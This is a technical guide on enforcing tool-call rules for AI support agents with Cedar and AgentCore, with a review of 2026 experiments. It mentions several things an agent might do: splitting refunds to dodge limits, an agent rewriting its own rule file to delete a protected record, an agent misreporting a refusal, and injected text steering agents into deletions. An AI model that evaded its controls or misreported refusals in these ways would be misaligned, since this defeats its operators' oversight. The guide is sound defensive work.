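  permits/        one file per permit, such as refund_clerk.cedar
  forbids/        one file per forbid
  emergency/      stop rules that normal releases leave out
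  schema/         a copy of the schema AgentCore generated
  tests/ALLOW/    calls the engine must allow
  tests/DENY/     calls the engine must refuse
  environments/   development.json, staging.json, production.json
```

The file `production.json` contains the values for production:

```json
{
  "gateway_arn": "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:gateway/support",
  "engine_mode": "ENFORCE",
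  "clerk_limit": 200,
  "supervisor_limit": 1000
}
```

The gateway's identifier has to differ between environments. A limit may also differ if there is a reason, such as the retailer wanting to start production at $50 while staging tests the full $200. But each different limit needs its own test calls, so it is easier to keep limits the same. The forbid rules should take only the gateway's identifier as a parameter, so that nobody can weaken the $5,000 ceiling by editing a settings file.

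### A Terraform example and its gaps

レオナ, in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policyを試してみた*, builds an agent that orders office supplies and may only place orders under ¥5,000. The article uses Terraform, a program that creates cloud resources from text files. The development files are in the `envs/dev` folder, and the spending limit and the engine's mode are variables. Terraform creates the gateway and inserts its identifier into the rule, so nobody has to copy it. In the test, the gateway allowed a ¥3,000 order for paper and refused an ¥8,000 order for a chair.

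The version of Terraform's AWS add-on in the article could create an engine but not a rule. A script therefore looks for a rule with the right name, updates it if it exists and creates it if it doesn't. This works for a demonstration, but a production team would run into three gaps:

| Event | Result with this code |
|---|---|
| Somebody edits the live rule by hand | Terraform's own copy hasn't changed, so the script doesn't run and the edit stays |
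| The team renames the rule | The script creates a second rule and leaves the old one active |
| The team changes the mode from log-only to enforce | The command that sets the mode doesn't run again, so the gateway still blocks nothing |

The last gap exists because Terraform runs such a command only when it creates or replaces the block containing it, and changing the mode doesn't replace the block.

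Renaming is most dangerous when a rule's name contains its limit. If the retailer lowered a limit from $250 to $200 and renamed `clerk_under_250` to `clerk_under_200`, both permits would be active and clerks could still refund $249. Names like `refund_clerk` avoid this.

AWS Fundamentals' *aws_bedrockagentcore_policy* lists a Terraform resource for the rules themselves, so newer versions may not need the script. CloudFormation can also manage rules, and it replaces a rule when its name changes. AWS's sample release code calls a function named `create_or_get_policy`, which, judging by its name, returns an existing rule without changing it. A team that copies the code should check that a second release updates the rule's text.

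### Raising the clerks' limit to $250

Suppose supervisors approve nearly every refund between $200 and $249 that clerks send them, and the finance department agrees to raise the clerks' limit to $250. A developer changes `clerk_limit` to 250 in all three parameter files. In the test calls, the finance department changes the expected result for the clerk's $200 refund from `DENY` to `ALLOW` and adds calls for $249 and $250 for each role. The engine should now allow eight of the 21 calls.

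The developer submits these edits together as a pull request, a proposed change that others must approve. The automated checks run on the filled-in rules for each environment and should report that the new rules are more permissive for refunds and equivalent for every other tool.

After approval, a release script installs the rules in staging and waits until each one is active. Testers acting as a clerk then ask the staging agent for a $225 refund. If the agent's system prompt still mentions a $200 limit, the agent may tell the clerk to find a supervisor without trying the refund, which test calls to the engine wouldn't reveal. The same release therefore has to include the new prompt.

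When the staging tests pass, a second person approves the release to production, and the script installs the same version of the repository there. AgentCore updates rules one at a time, so the order matters when a release changes several. Suppose the retailer raises the limit and also forbids clerks from refunding gift-card orders. If the script installs the new permit first, a clerk's agent can briefly refund $225 on a gift-card order, which neither the old rules nor the new ones allow. The script should install changes that narrow access before changes that widen it.

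If the higher limit causes trouble, the developer reverses the change in the repository and releases again, though this doesn't undo refunds that customers have already received. The retailer needs the repository because AgentCore doesn't appear to keep old rules. According to AWS's *UpdatePolicy*, an update replaces the rule's definition, and the response includes the time of the update but no version number. Arroyo writes that the engine keeps versions for rollback, but AWS's reference pages show no way to retrieve one.

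According to AWS's *AgentCore Runtime versioning and endpoints*, every update to a hosted agent creates an immutable version, and a production endpoint can point to an older version than a staging endpoint. Pointing production back to an older version restores the agent's code and configuration but not the rules that applied at the time. The release script can write the repository's version into each rule's description so staff can find the rules that belong with an agent.

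A rollback can fail if the tool has changed in the meantime. For example, if `process_refund` no longer has an `amount` argument, AgentCore will reject the old permit, and the retailer has to restore the old tool first.

When agents load rules from a file, each running agent has its own copy. Jinno (2026), in *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*, stored the file in S3, AWS's file storage. A new file took effect only after the agent's program downloaded it and called `reload()`, which keeps the old rules if the new file is invalid. An agent that runs for days without reloading would keep the $250 limit after a rollback.

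### Who may change the rules

The support agent must not be able to edit the engine. The gateway needs permission only to read the engine and request decisions, and AWS's *interface IPolicyEngine* describes separate grants for these. In production, only the release script should be able to create, update or delete rules. The retailer should restrict the `UpdateGateway` operation just as tightly, because it sets the engine's mode and anyone who can call it could switch off enforcement without changing a rule.

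The risk is greater when the agent and its rules are in the same program. In Jinno's test, the program rewrote and reloaded its own rule file, and the agent could then delete a record that the engine had protected. An agent with a tool for writing files might be able to edit the rule file too, and its edit would take effect at the next reload or restart. The file should be read-only for the agent's process.

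AWS introduced resource control policies for AgentCore in November, according to its *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. These policies limit access to AgentCore resources across an organisation. The retailer could probably use one to let only the release script change the rules, even if somebody gave a developer too many permissions.

People need different approvals for different changes:

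| Change in production | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Tighten a permit or add a forbid | Another developer |
| Add or loosen a permit | Another developer and the owner of the business rule |
| Loosen or delete a forbid | The data owner and the security team |
| Change the release script | The data owner and the security team |

Forbid rules need stricter reviewers because they limit the harm from a careless permit. If these rules are kept in their own folder, common code-hosting services can require particular reviewers for it. The release script can also reject production rules with any mode except `ENFORCE`.

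In an emergency, waiting for two approvals could do more harm than a mistaken stop. An engineer on call should be able to add a prepared forbid directly to the engine. She must then copy it into the repository the same day. Otherwise, the next release might delete the forbid and restart the faulty refunds, or the forbid might stay in place after everyone has forgotten why it exists. Removing the forbid widens access, so a second person should have to approve the removal.

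### Finding edits made outside the repository

An administrator can still change a live rule by hand, sometimes by accident. The sample update command in AWS's *Manage Policies and Policy Engines* replaces a rule's text with `permit(principal, action, resource);`. Anyone who ran it with a production rule's identifier might give every caller access to every tool.

A nightly script can catch this. It lists every rule in the engine, retrieves the text of each and compares the results with the last release. Let *R* be the released rules and *E* the rules in the engine, where each entry consists of a name, a text and a mode. Then:

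| Comparison | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *R* = *E* | Nobody has changed the rules |
| An entry is in *E* but not in *R* | Somebody added a rule or altered one |
| An entry is in *R* but not in *E* | Somebody deleted a rule or altered one |

The comparison must include the mode because a forbid rule with the right text blocks nothing in log-only mode. The script should also check which engine the gateway uses, whether the gateway enforces that engine's decisions, and what rate limits the gateway has, since a rate limit of zero blocks a caller completely.

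The script should alert somebody instead of restoring the released rules, because someone may have edited the rules as an emergency stop. Whoever receives the alert can find out who made the edit, then add it to the repository or reverse it.

### Log-only mode

In log-only mode, the engine evaluates calls and records its decisions without acting on them. AgentCore can apply this mode to a whole engine or to a single rule, as AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains:

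| Engine's mode | Rule's mode | Effect on calls |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce | Active | The rule counts |
| Enforce | Log-only | The rule doesn't count, but the active rules do |
| Log-only | Either | No rule counts |

Before raising the clerks' limit in production, the retailer could add a second clerks' permit with the $250 limit in log-only mode. For each call, AgentCore works out whether the new rule would have changed the decision, which AWS calls a decision flip. A clerk's $225 refund would count as one, because the engine refuses it now and the new permit would allow it. To preview a lower limit, the retailer would need a log-only forbid, since adding a permit can't narrow access.

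AgentCore compares each log-only rule with the active rules but not with other log-only rules. If the retailer tested the new limit and the gift-card forbid together in log-only mode, a $225 refund on a gift-card order would count as a flip for the permit, even though the engine would still refuse the refund once both rules were active.

According to AWS, if the number of flips stays at zero, activating the rule won't block current traffic. A count of zero is weaker evidence for rare calls. If *n* independent calls produce no flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so 3,000 calls without a flip are compatible with a rate of one in 1,000. Arroyo recommends one to two weeks of log-only mode, which might not include a sale or the end of a month. AWS also has a metric for incomplete evaluations, which is worth checking because a rule that the engine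 didn't evaluate can't produce a flip.

A gateway in log-only mode blocks nothing. If somebody switches the production gateway to this mode to test one new rule, every other rule stops being enforced too, and an agent could delete customers. Testing the new rule individually avoids this. On a new gateway that has never enforced any rules, the retailer should leave out `export_customers` and `delete_customer` until enforcement is on.

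A gateway can also be in log-only mode by accident. AWS lists the default as enforce in its guide to log-only mode but as log-only in its CDK documentation, and AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* requires the setting. The retailer should always set the mode explicitly, then test it with a call that the engine should refuse.

**The log misjudges what follows a refusal.** Suppose a clerk's agent requests a $250 refund while the limit is $200. In log-only mode, the refund goes through and the agent has no reason to try anything else. With enforcement on, it would have to react:

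| Reaction to a real refusal | Log-only record | Record with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the clerk to ask a supervisor | 1 Deny | 1 Deny |
| Repeat the call three times | 1 Deny | 4 Deny |
| Split the refund into $199 and $51 | 1 Deny | 1 Deny, 2 Allow |

From the log in the last row, the rule would appear to have prevented the whole refund, but the customer would still have received $199 before `process_refund` rejected a second refund on the same order. The log can also contain more denials than enforcing the rule would produce, because an agent that can't look up an order may give up, whereas in log-only mode it continues and may trigger several more.

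The record of a conversation is therefore most reliable up to the first call that the engine would have refused. The retailer should count the conversations with at least one such call instead of the total number of denials. To learn what agents do after a refusal, it has to enforce the rules, first in staging and then for a small group of clerks.

People adapt their requests to the rules. Clerks who know about the $200 limit rarely ask the agent for a $225 refund, so the logs from a log-only permit would show fewer of these requests than clerks will make once the limit rises.

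### When refusals suddenly rise

Arroyo suggests three explanations for a sudden rise in refusals: a mistake in a new configuration, an attack, or a bug that makes the agent confuse one context with another. The pattern of refusals helps to tell them apart:

| Pattern | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| All tools and all roles, starting at one moment | An emergency forbid, missing role claims or an unavailable encryption key |
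| One tool, just after a release | The changed rule or the tool's arguments |
| One caller trying many tools | A planted instruction, a stolen token or the wrong role |
| The same call again and again | An agent that retries after a refusal |
| Many callers, just after an agent update | The new model or prompt |

A company can encrypt its rules with its own key, but AWS warns that AgentCore will refuse every call if it can't access that key.

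AgentCore counts evaluation errors separately from denials. A rise in errors without a rise in denials needs urgent investigation, because Cedar skips a forbid that causes an error. An unexpected fall in denials may mean that somebody deleted a forbid or turned off enforcement. The retailer can test for this with an hourly script that uses a viewer's token to request the deletion of a customer who doesn't exist. If the call reaches the tool, the script alerts the security team.

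### Requests for exceptions

A clerk who needs to refund $400 to one customer should ask a supervisor to make the refund or approve it. Editing a rule for a single customer takes longer and may leave the permit in place after the refund. If supervisors keep approving the same request, the retailer should consider changing the limit for everyone.

Some exceptions last for days. If all the supervisors at a small office are away over New Year, the retailer could let one clerk make larger refunds until they return. The permit's scope would name her with `principal == AgentCore::OAuthUser::"clerk-17"`, and its conditions would be:

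```
when {
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount < 1000 &&
  context.system.now < datetime("2027-01-04T00:00:00Z")
};
```

The permit expires on 4 January even if nobody deletes it. It gives her less access than the supervisor role would, since she still can't apply discounts. The $5,000 forbid still applies to her.

### What to tell the agent about a refusal

The designers of these systems disagree about how much an agent should learn when the engine refuses a call. Strands Agents returns an explanation to the model. In Jinno's test, the agent told the user that a Cedar policy had denied the deletion and suggested asking an administrator. In another test, an agent had to email three people under the condition `call_count < 3`. It sent two emails and reported that the third had failed for lack of permission. (The counter therefore seems to include the call under review, which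 means that the Strands sample with `< 5` does allow only four emails.)

Millstone and colleagues return only an opaque failure to the agent, with no rule names or reasons, so an attacker who controls the agent learns less about the rules. But an agent that isn't given a reason may give the user a wrong one. When the gateway refused the ¥8,000 chair, レオナ's agent told the user that the tool was unavailable, although its prompt instructed it to report refusals. A user who believed this would probably try again later.

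Hiding a numerical limit also protects it only slightly, because an attacker can find any whole-dollar limit up to $1,024 in ten attempts by halving the range each time. Millstone and colleagues exclude this kind of probing from their security goals. For refunds, each successful attempt also pays out money, so limits on total refunds matter more than keeping the limit secret.

The retailer's clerks already know their limit, so the agent can be told it too. An explanation might lead the agent to split a $250 refund, but `process_refund` blocks a second refund on the same order. For rules about fraud or suspended users, the agent should receive only a general refusal, because the reason could help the person the rule is meant to stop.

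The most useful explanation includes a next step, such as asking a supervisor. The agent's software can show the explanation to the clerk directly, so its wording doesn't depend on the model.

### When a tool's arguments change

The automated checks catch a renamed argument or a new type, but other changes pass every check:

| Change to `process_refund` | Effect on the existing rules |
|---|---|
| Rename `amount` or change its type | They fail validation |
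| Keep `amount` but switch from dollars to cents | They pass, but clerks can refund at most $1.99 |
| Add an optional `pay_to_account` | They pass, and the agent can send refunds to any account the tool accepts |

Adding the account argument is the most dangerous change. Default deny blocks a new tool until somebody writes a permit, but it doesn't block a new argument on a tool that agents are already allowed to call. The retailer should require a rule reviewer to approve any change to a tool's arguments. The release script can compare the gateway's current schema with the copy in the repository and stop if they differ.

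Suppose the retailer wants to refund amounts such as $149.50, so the tool has to take cents. Adding an optional `amount_cents` beside `amount` would be risky because the permit would test only `amount`. A call with an `amount` of 1 and an `amount_cents` of 90000 might then pay out $900.

It is safer to register a second tool, `process_refund_cents`, and leave the old one unchanged. No role can call the new tool at first. The retailer writes permits for it, tests them in staging and releases them before switching the agent to the new tool. The retailer then removes the old tool's permits and finally the old tool.

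Rules that name the old tool don't cover the new one. Before any permit for the new tool goes live, the retailer has to extend the $5,000 forbid rule, the prepared emergency stop and the clerks' daily total to cover that tool. If the daily total counted only the old tool, a clerk could refund $1,000 through each tool on the day of the switch.

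## What experiments show about enforced rules

Four studies from 2026 used simulated tasks to measure how much harm enforced rules prevent, how much useful work they stop, or both.

### A benchmark on mock business systems

Millstone and colleagues, who designed the two-tier system of owners' and agents' rules, tested it on mock versions of Jira, which tracks software issues, and ServiceNow, which handles IT requests. They wrote 71 tasks, grouped into 35 clusters of similar scenarios, and gave them to two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran every task three times with each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials.

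The main comparison is between two groups of agents given the same prompt, which contained six rules for handling data. In one group, a gateway also enforced rules on every call. A run counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, if the final answer contained an exact protected value, or if a forbidden change went through.

| Outcome, all four models | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and enforced |
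|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt made agents more discreet in their answers, but the models still received protected data in about half the runs.

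Larger clusters carry more weight in these percentages. When the researchers gave every cluster equal weight, enforcement reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.7 to 54.9. Enforcement did better than the prompt alone in 23 of the 34 clusters they could compare and tied in the other 11.

### Fewer finished tasks, more safe ones

Enforcement lowered task fulfilment from 79.1% to 60.9%, but raised safe and useful completion by 21.8 points with clusters weighted equally. Both can happen because a task counts as fulfilled when the agent does what the user asked, even if the rules forbid it. Out of 100 tasks, agents with only the prompt finished about 79, 22 of them safely, while agents under enforcement finished about 61, 59 of them safely.

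Some of the lost tasks were ones that the rules were meant to stop:

| What the rules should do with the task | Tasks | Fulfilled under enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Let it through unchanged | 5 | 90.0% |
| Let it through with some data removed or narrowed | 54 | 71.7% |
| Hold it for approval | 2 | 0% |
| Refuse it | 10 | 0% |

The weighted average of these rates is the 60.9% in the results. With the rules enforced, even a perfect agent could have fulfilled only 59 of the 71 tasks, or 83%. If agents without enforcement fulfilled the other 12 at their average rate, those tasks would account for about 13 of the 18 percentage points lost. The remaining 5 or so would be a real loss, from tasks that the rules allow but that agents couldn't finish with the data they received.

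The researchers chose tasks on which the rules would usually have to act, so the retailer shouldn't expect to lose 18% of its ordinary work. Only five of the 71 tasks needed no intervention, which is too few to estimate how often the rules would interfere with a harmless request.

### How much came from refusing calls

Because Millstone and colleagues' gateway also narrows queries and hides data, they measured what each layer contributed by adding the layers one at a time to Claude Sonnet 4.6:

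| Protection | Runs with no failure | Task fulfilled | Safe and useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse calls, narrow queries and filter records | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| Also remove fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Also mask fields and guard writes | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Also mask patterns in text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

With only the prompt, 38.1% of Sonnet's runs had no failure. Refusing calls, narrowing queries and filtering records together raised that share by less than nine percentage points. The other layers produced most of the improvement, because most tasks involved a permitted record that also contained something protected.

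The fall from 57.6% to 0.2% is therefore not an estimate of what permits and forbids would achieve alone. If `get_order` returned a customer's full card number, a permit could only allow or refuse the whole call, so the retailer would have to change the tool to leave the number out. The fall in forbidden changes, from 5.5% to zero, is closer to what refund limits are meant to achieve, although the layer that guards writes also contributed to it.

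### Remaining failures and limits of the benchmark

Across all 1,065 trials with full enforcement, four answers (0.4%) contained an exact protected value. Each time, the gateway had withheld the value, but the agent inferred it from data it was allowed to see. The two AI models that graded the answers also checked for protected facts that the agent had paraphrased. In the main comparison, one grader found them in 1.6% of enforced runs and the other in 2.1%, compared with 8.8% and 8.2% of runs with the prompt alone.

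In 20 of the tasks, another model played an attacker who adapted to the agent's replies. Failures occurred in 74.9% of completed runs with only the prompt and in 0.9% with enforcement.

Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda, which builds a system of this kind, so an independent repetition would be useful. They tested mock systems, and a defect in the mocks affected 116 trials in the main comparison. Excluding those trials changes the reduction from 41.2 points to 40.5. The experiment didn't cover the write controls of Redpanda's production system, the release of a held call after approval, or rules about earlier calls. It therefore doesn't directly support the retailer's $1,000 daily total or its approval permit.

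### Checks on arguments in three other agents

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes checks that more closely resemble the retailer's refund limits. The researchers added them to the tools of three agents. One agent changes airline bookings, one is a voice assistant in a car, and one reads and updates medical records. The researchers put the full policy in every agent's prompt, then ran the agents with and without software that refused tool calls that broke the rules.

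| Agent and model | Runs that broke a checkable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, violations fell to zero because the software refused every call that would have counted as a violation. Completion rates are more informative, and they rose in all four comparisons, although the two airline increases could be due to chance.

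Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal helped because it identified the rule the agent had broken, so the agent could try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result. Millstone and colleagues' gateway returned only a failure, with no reason given. The difference in messages might explain part of the difference in completed work, but the tasks also differed, and neither team compared the two kinds of message.

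One of the airline checks is weak because it relies on a user ID that comes from the agent instead of a signed token. Hong and colleagues added the ID to the tool for cancelling tickets so that the software could compare it with the ticket's owner.

Badly fitting checks can also stop legitimate work. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested ToolGuard, an existing system that turns a policy into a code check for each tool, on airline tasks with GPT-5.4. The agent handled 96.9% of forbidden requests correctly, up from 86.5%, but completed only 21.2% of permitted changes, down from 43.3%. Hong and colleagues wrote their own checks and saw no such loss on similar tasks. The retailer should measure both completed and refused refunds in staging.

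### How much of a written policy can become rules

A company's policy also covers what an agent says, but a policy engine can check only the agent's tool calls. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used language models to turn a 56-item clinical policy into Cedar rules. Hong and colleagues had generated that policy with language models for their medical agent.

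The published rules cover 17 of the 56 items, or about 30%. Most of the omitted items concern the agent's words or judgement:

| Kind of item left out | Example |
|---|---|
| How the agent presents itself and its reasoning | Describing its role to the user |
| What it includes in an answer | Summarising a record instead of pasting all of it |
| Whether it invents or assumes something | Filling in details that the user didn't give |
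| Whether it reports its work truthfully | Claiming success without verifying it |
| Whether it needed a tool at all | Looking up more than the task requires |

A retailer's policy has similar items, such as never promising a delivery date. No rule on `process_refund` can enforce that, because the agent would make the promise in a message to the customer.

Only five of the 17 encoded items can be decided from the call itself. The other 12 need facts about the conversation, which separate software works out before Cedar evaluates the rule. For instance, nobody may order medication until the user has confirmed an allergy review. Cedar applies this rule exactly, but the software infers the confirmation by searching the user's earlier messages for keywords such as "allergy", "reviewed" or "none".

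Estimates of the share of requirements that software can enforce depend heavily on what a check may look up. Hong and colleagues judged that software could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements for their three agents, or 74%, and that simple checks would be enough for all but five of those. For the medical agent, the share was 34 of 57, or about 60%. They included checks that query a company's records, ask the user for confirmation or replace the agent's message with a fixed text.

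Kang and colleagues asked the narrower question of which requirements can be checked from a call's arguments alone. They classified the written policies of three customer-service agents:

| Agent | Requirements | Checkable from arguments alone | Require steps in a certain order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 43 | 14 | 2 |
| Retail | 28 | 0 | 1 |
| Telecom | 50 | 1 | 27 |

The zero for retail is the most relevant result here. In that benchmark, a tool receives an order number, but the policy depends on facts the call doesn't include, such as whether the order is still pending. The support agent has the same problem with the age of an order or the type of account. Its $200 limit can be checked from the call, which includes the amount, but for most other rules the retailer will need an interceptor or a check inside the tool.

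### What the clinical rules did to agents

Mondl and colleagues applied their rules to recordings of earlier runs. On ordinary medical tasks, the rules would have blocked at least one call in 173 of 300 runs. In many runs, the agent only looked something up. The rules would have blocked 79 of the 84 runs in which it tried to change a record.

The researchers present the high block rate as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy than Hong and colleagues' checks did. It could also mean that the rules would stop most useful work, since nobody had designed these tasks to provoke violations. Replaying a recording can't show whether they would, because it doesn't include the agent's response to a refusal. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before any change. A live agent might have done so after the first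 refusal and then succeeded.

Two of the published forbid rules also conflict. One blocks a service request, such as an order for a test, with any priority other than `stat`, the medical term for "immediately". The other blocks `stat` unless the user asked for urgency. If the user didn't, the request can pass both rules only if it has no priority. The `stat` requirement came from the benchmark's software rather than the written policy, and it fired 280 times.

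The rule set also starts with a rule that permits everything and uses forbid rules to block what is unsafe, so the study gives no evidence about allowlists.

### Whether any study isolates one practice

None of the four studies isolates the effect of tool lists, input conditions, forbid rules or separate engines. Each tested a bundle:

| Practice | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
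| List the tools each role may call | Uppala's test of hidden tools and Luo and colleagues' test of roles | Real employees and their roles |
| Put limits in input conditions | Hong and colleagues' checks on calls | A version without the added confirmations and fixed messages |
| Keep forbids for invariants | Mondl and colleagues' replay | A live test, and a comparison with permits alone |
| Hold a separate engine for each environment | None | Any experiment |

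Hong and colleagues isolated a related choice, whether to give an agent general or narrow tools. Their medical agent first had two tools that could send almost any request to the records system, and it broke a checkable rule in 39% of runs. When they replaced these with eight narrow tools and added no checks, the rate fell to 23%. Completed tasks also fell, from 64% to 59%. This supports splitting broad tools, but it also shows that narrow tools still need checks.

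Experiments are scarce partly because most benchmarks include no rules to enforce. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 agent safety and security benchmarks. Forty-nine gave the agent no policy, and only seven had requirements specific enough to verify.

The argument for separate engines is based on how shared engines work, not on experiments. No one has measured how often a mistake in a shared engine reaches production or how much damage it does.

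### Models that check what rules can't

For parts of a policy that are hard to write as rules, a company can have a second language model check the agent. Kang and colleagues' system, PolicyGuide, turns a written policy into a graph of steps. After each user message, a model identifies which steps the agent has completed and sends it instructions for what to do next. If the agent tries to change something too early, the system blocks the tool call and returns a message describing what is missing.

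They compared PolicyGuide with an unguided agent and with PolicyGuard, their earlier system, in which a model checks only the calls that would change something. The scores are the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 got right in all four attempts:

| Agent | Unguided | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

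The large gain is in telecom, where more than half the requirements specify the order of steps. Many of those steps are instructions to the customer, such as turning off airplane mode, so a gateway has no tool call to block. The differences in retail could easily be due to chance. A support agent that mostly looks up orders and gives refunds may therefore gain little from this kind of guidance.

PolicyGuide gives weaker guarantees than a policy engine. Its verdicts come from a model and can be wrong, and it lets the agent continue if the checker fails. It also stops only the first premature change after each user message. In tests, 8.7% of users' attempts to manipulate the agent succeeded with PolicyGuide, compared with 20.0% without it.

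### Delay and cost

The checker also slows conversations down. A simulated retail conversation took 34.6 seconds without PolicyGuide and 193.6 seconds with it. Across the three agents, conversations took 5.45 to 5.78 times as long with PolicyGuide. The retail agent's checker ran about 7.4 times per conversation, so each check added roughly 21 seconds if the checks account for all the extra time. The checks cost between $0.34 and $0.56 per conversation, in addition to the cost of the agent's own model.

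None of the four studies reports how long a policy engine or gateway takes to decide a call. Millstone and colleagues' gateway makes no model calls, but they didn't measure its delay. HKU SPACE AI Hub's figure of under a millisecond covers only Cedar's evaluation, not network traffic or an interceptor's look-ups. The retailer should time the whole path on its own gateway, although ordinary rules are very unlikely to add close to 21 seconds.

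### Google's judge for tool calls

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* that Google began offering a judge model in preview in November. The judge compares each proposed tool call with rules written in plain language and with what the user asked for. A call runs only if it passes both comparisons. The comparison with the user's request is on by default, even if a company has written no rules.

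In Google's example, a finance agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to addresses at its own company. The judge allows an email to the controller and blocks one to an outside investor. When hidden text in a document leads the agent to try to delete some drafts, the judge blocks the call because the user never asked for the deletion.

Under the retailer's rules, a clerk's permit allows a $150 refund on the wrong order and an address change that came from a planted delivery note. A judge that knows what the clerk asked for might catch both.

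In exchange, the retailer could no longer be sure that the same call would always get the same answer. Google warns that the judge's verdicts may vary and recommends first testing it without blocking calls. The judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece. It bases its verdicts on the conversation, the agent's instructions and the written rules, so a company has to put any other fact the judge needs, such as the date of an earnings release, into the agent's instructions. A solver can't prove what the judge will allow, and the report on the preview gives no error rates.

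The retailer can limit the damage from a wrong verdict by using the judge only to refuse calls that the engine would otherwise allow. If *J* is the set of calls that the judge accepts, then

allowed = (*P* \ *F*) ∩ *J* ⊆ *P* \ *F*

The judge could then mistakenly block a legitimate refund, but it couldn't approve a $6,000 refund. If it wrongly refused 1% of calls, and the mistakes were independent, about 8% of conversations with eight calls would contain at least one wrong refusal.

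Millstone and colleagues tested a reviewer model that read the agent's messages after its tools had run. Failures still occurred in 58.6% of runs, compared with none under full enforcement on the same model, because the reviewer couldn't undo a change or remove data the agent had already received. The reviewer also needed 930 extra model calls. This result doesn't apply to Google's judge, which checks a call before it runs.

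### AWS Greenlight

AWS's Greenlight, in preview since 1 December, instead turns plain-language policies into fixed rules and, according to Pogorelec, blocks tool calls that violate them. Millward reports that it also looks for combinations of access that could let an agent do something unintended. At the retailer, such a search might flag the clerks' combined access to `get_order` and `update_address`.

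The retailer should keep its own test calls and run them again whenever a rule or tool changes, even if the rule has been proved. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports AWS's position that companies need to test each rule only once because a proof covers every situation. This is too optimistic, because a proof can't show that the rule was translated correctly from plain language, as AutoCedar's mistakes made clear, and a proved rule can stop doing what the finance department wanted if a tool switches from dollars to cents. The retailer also needs its own tests because the launch reports contain no measurements of how accurately Greenlight translates policies or how its rules affect agents' work.
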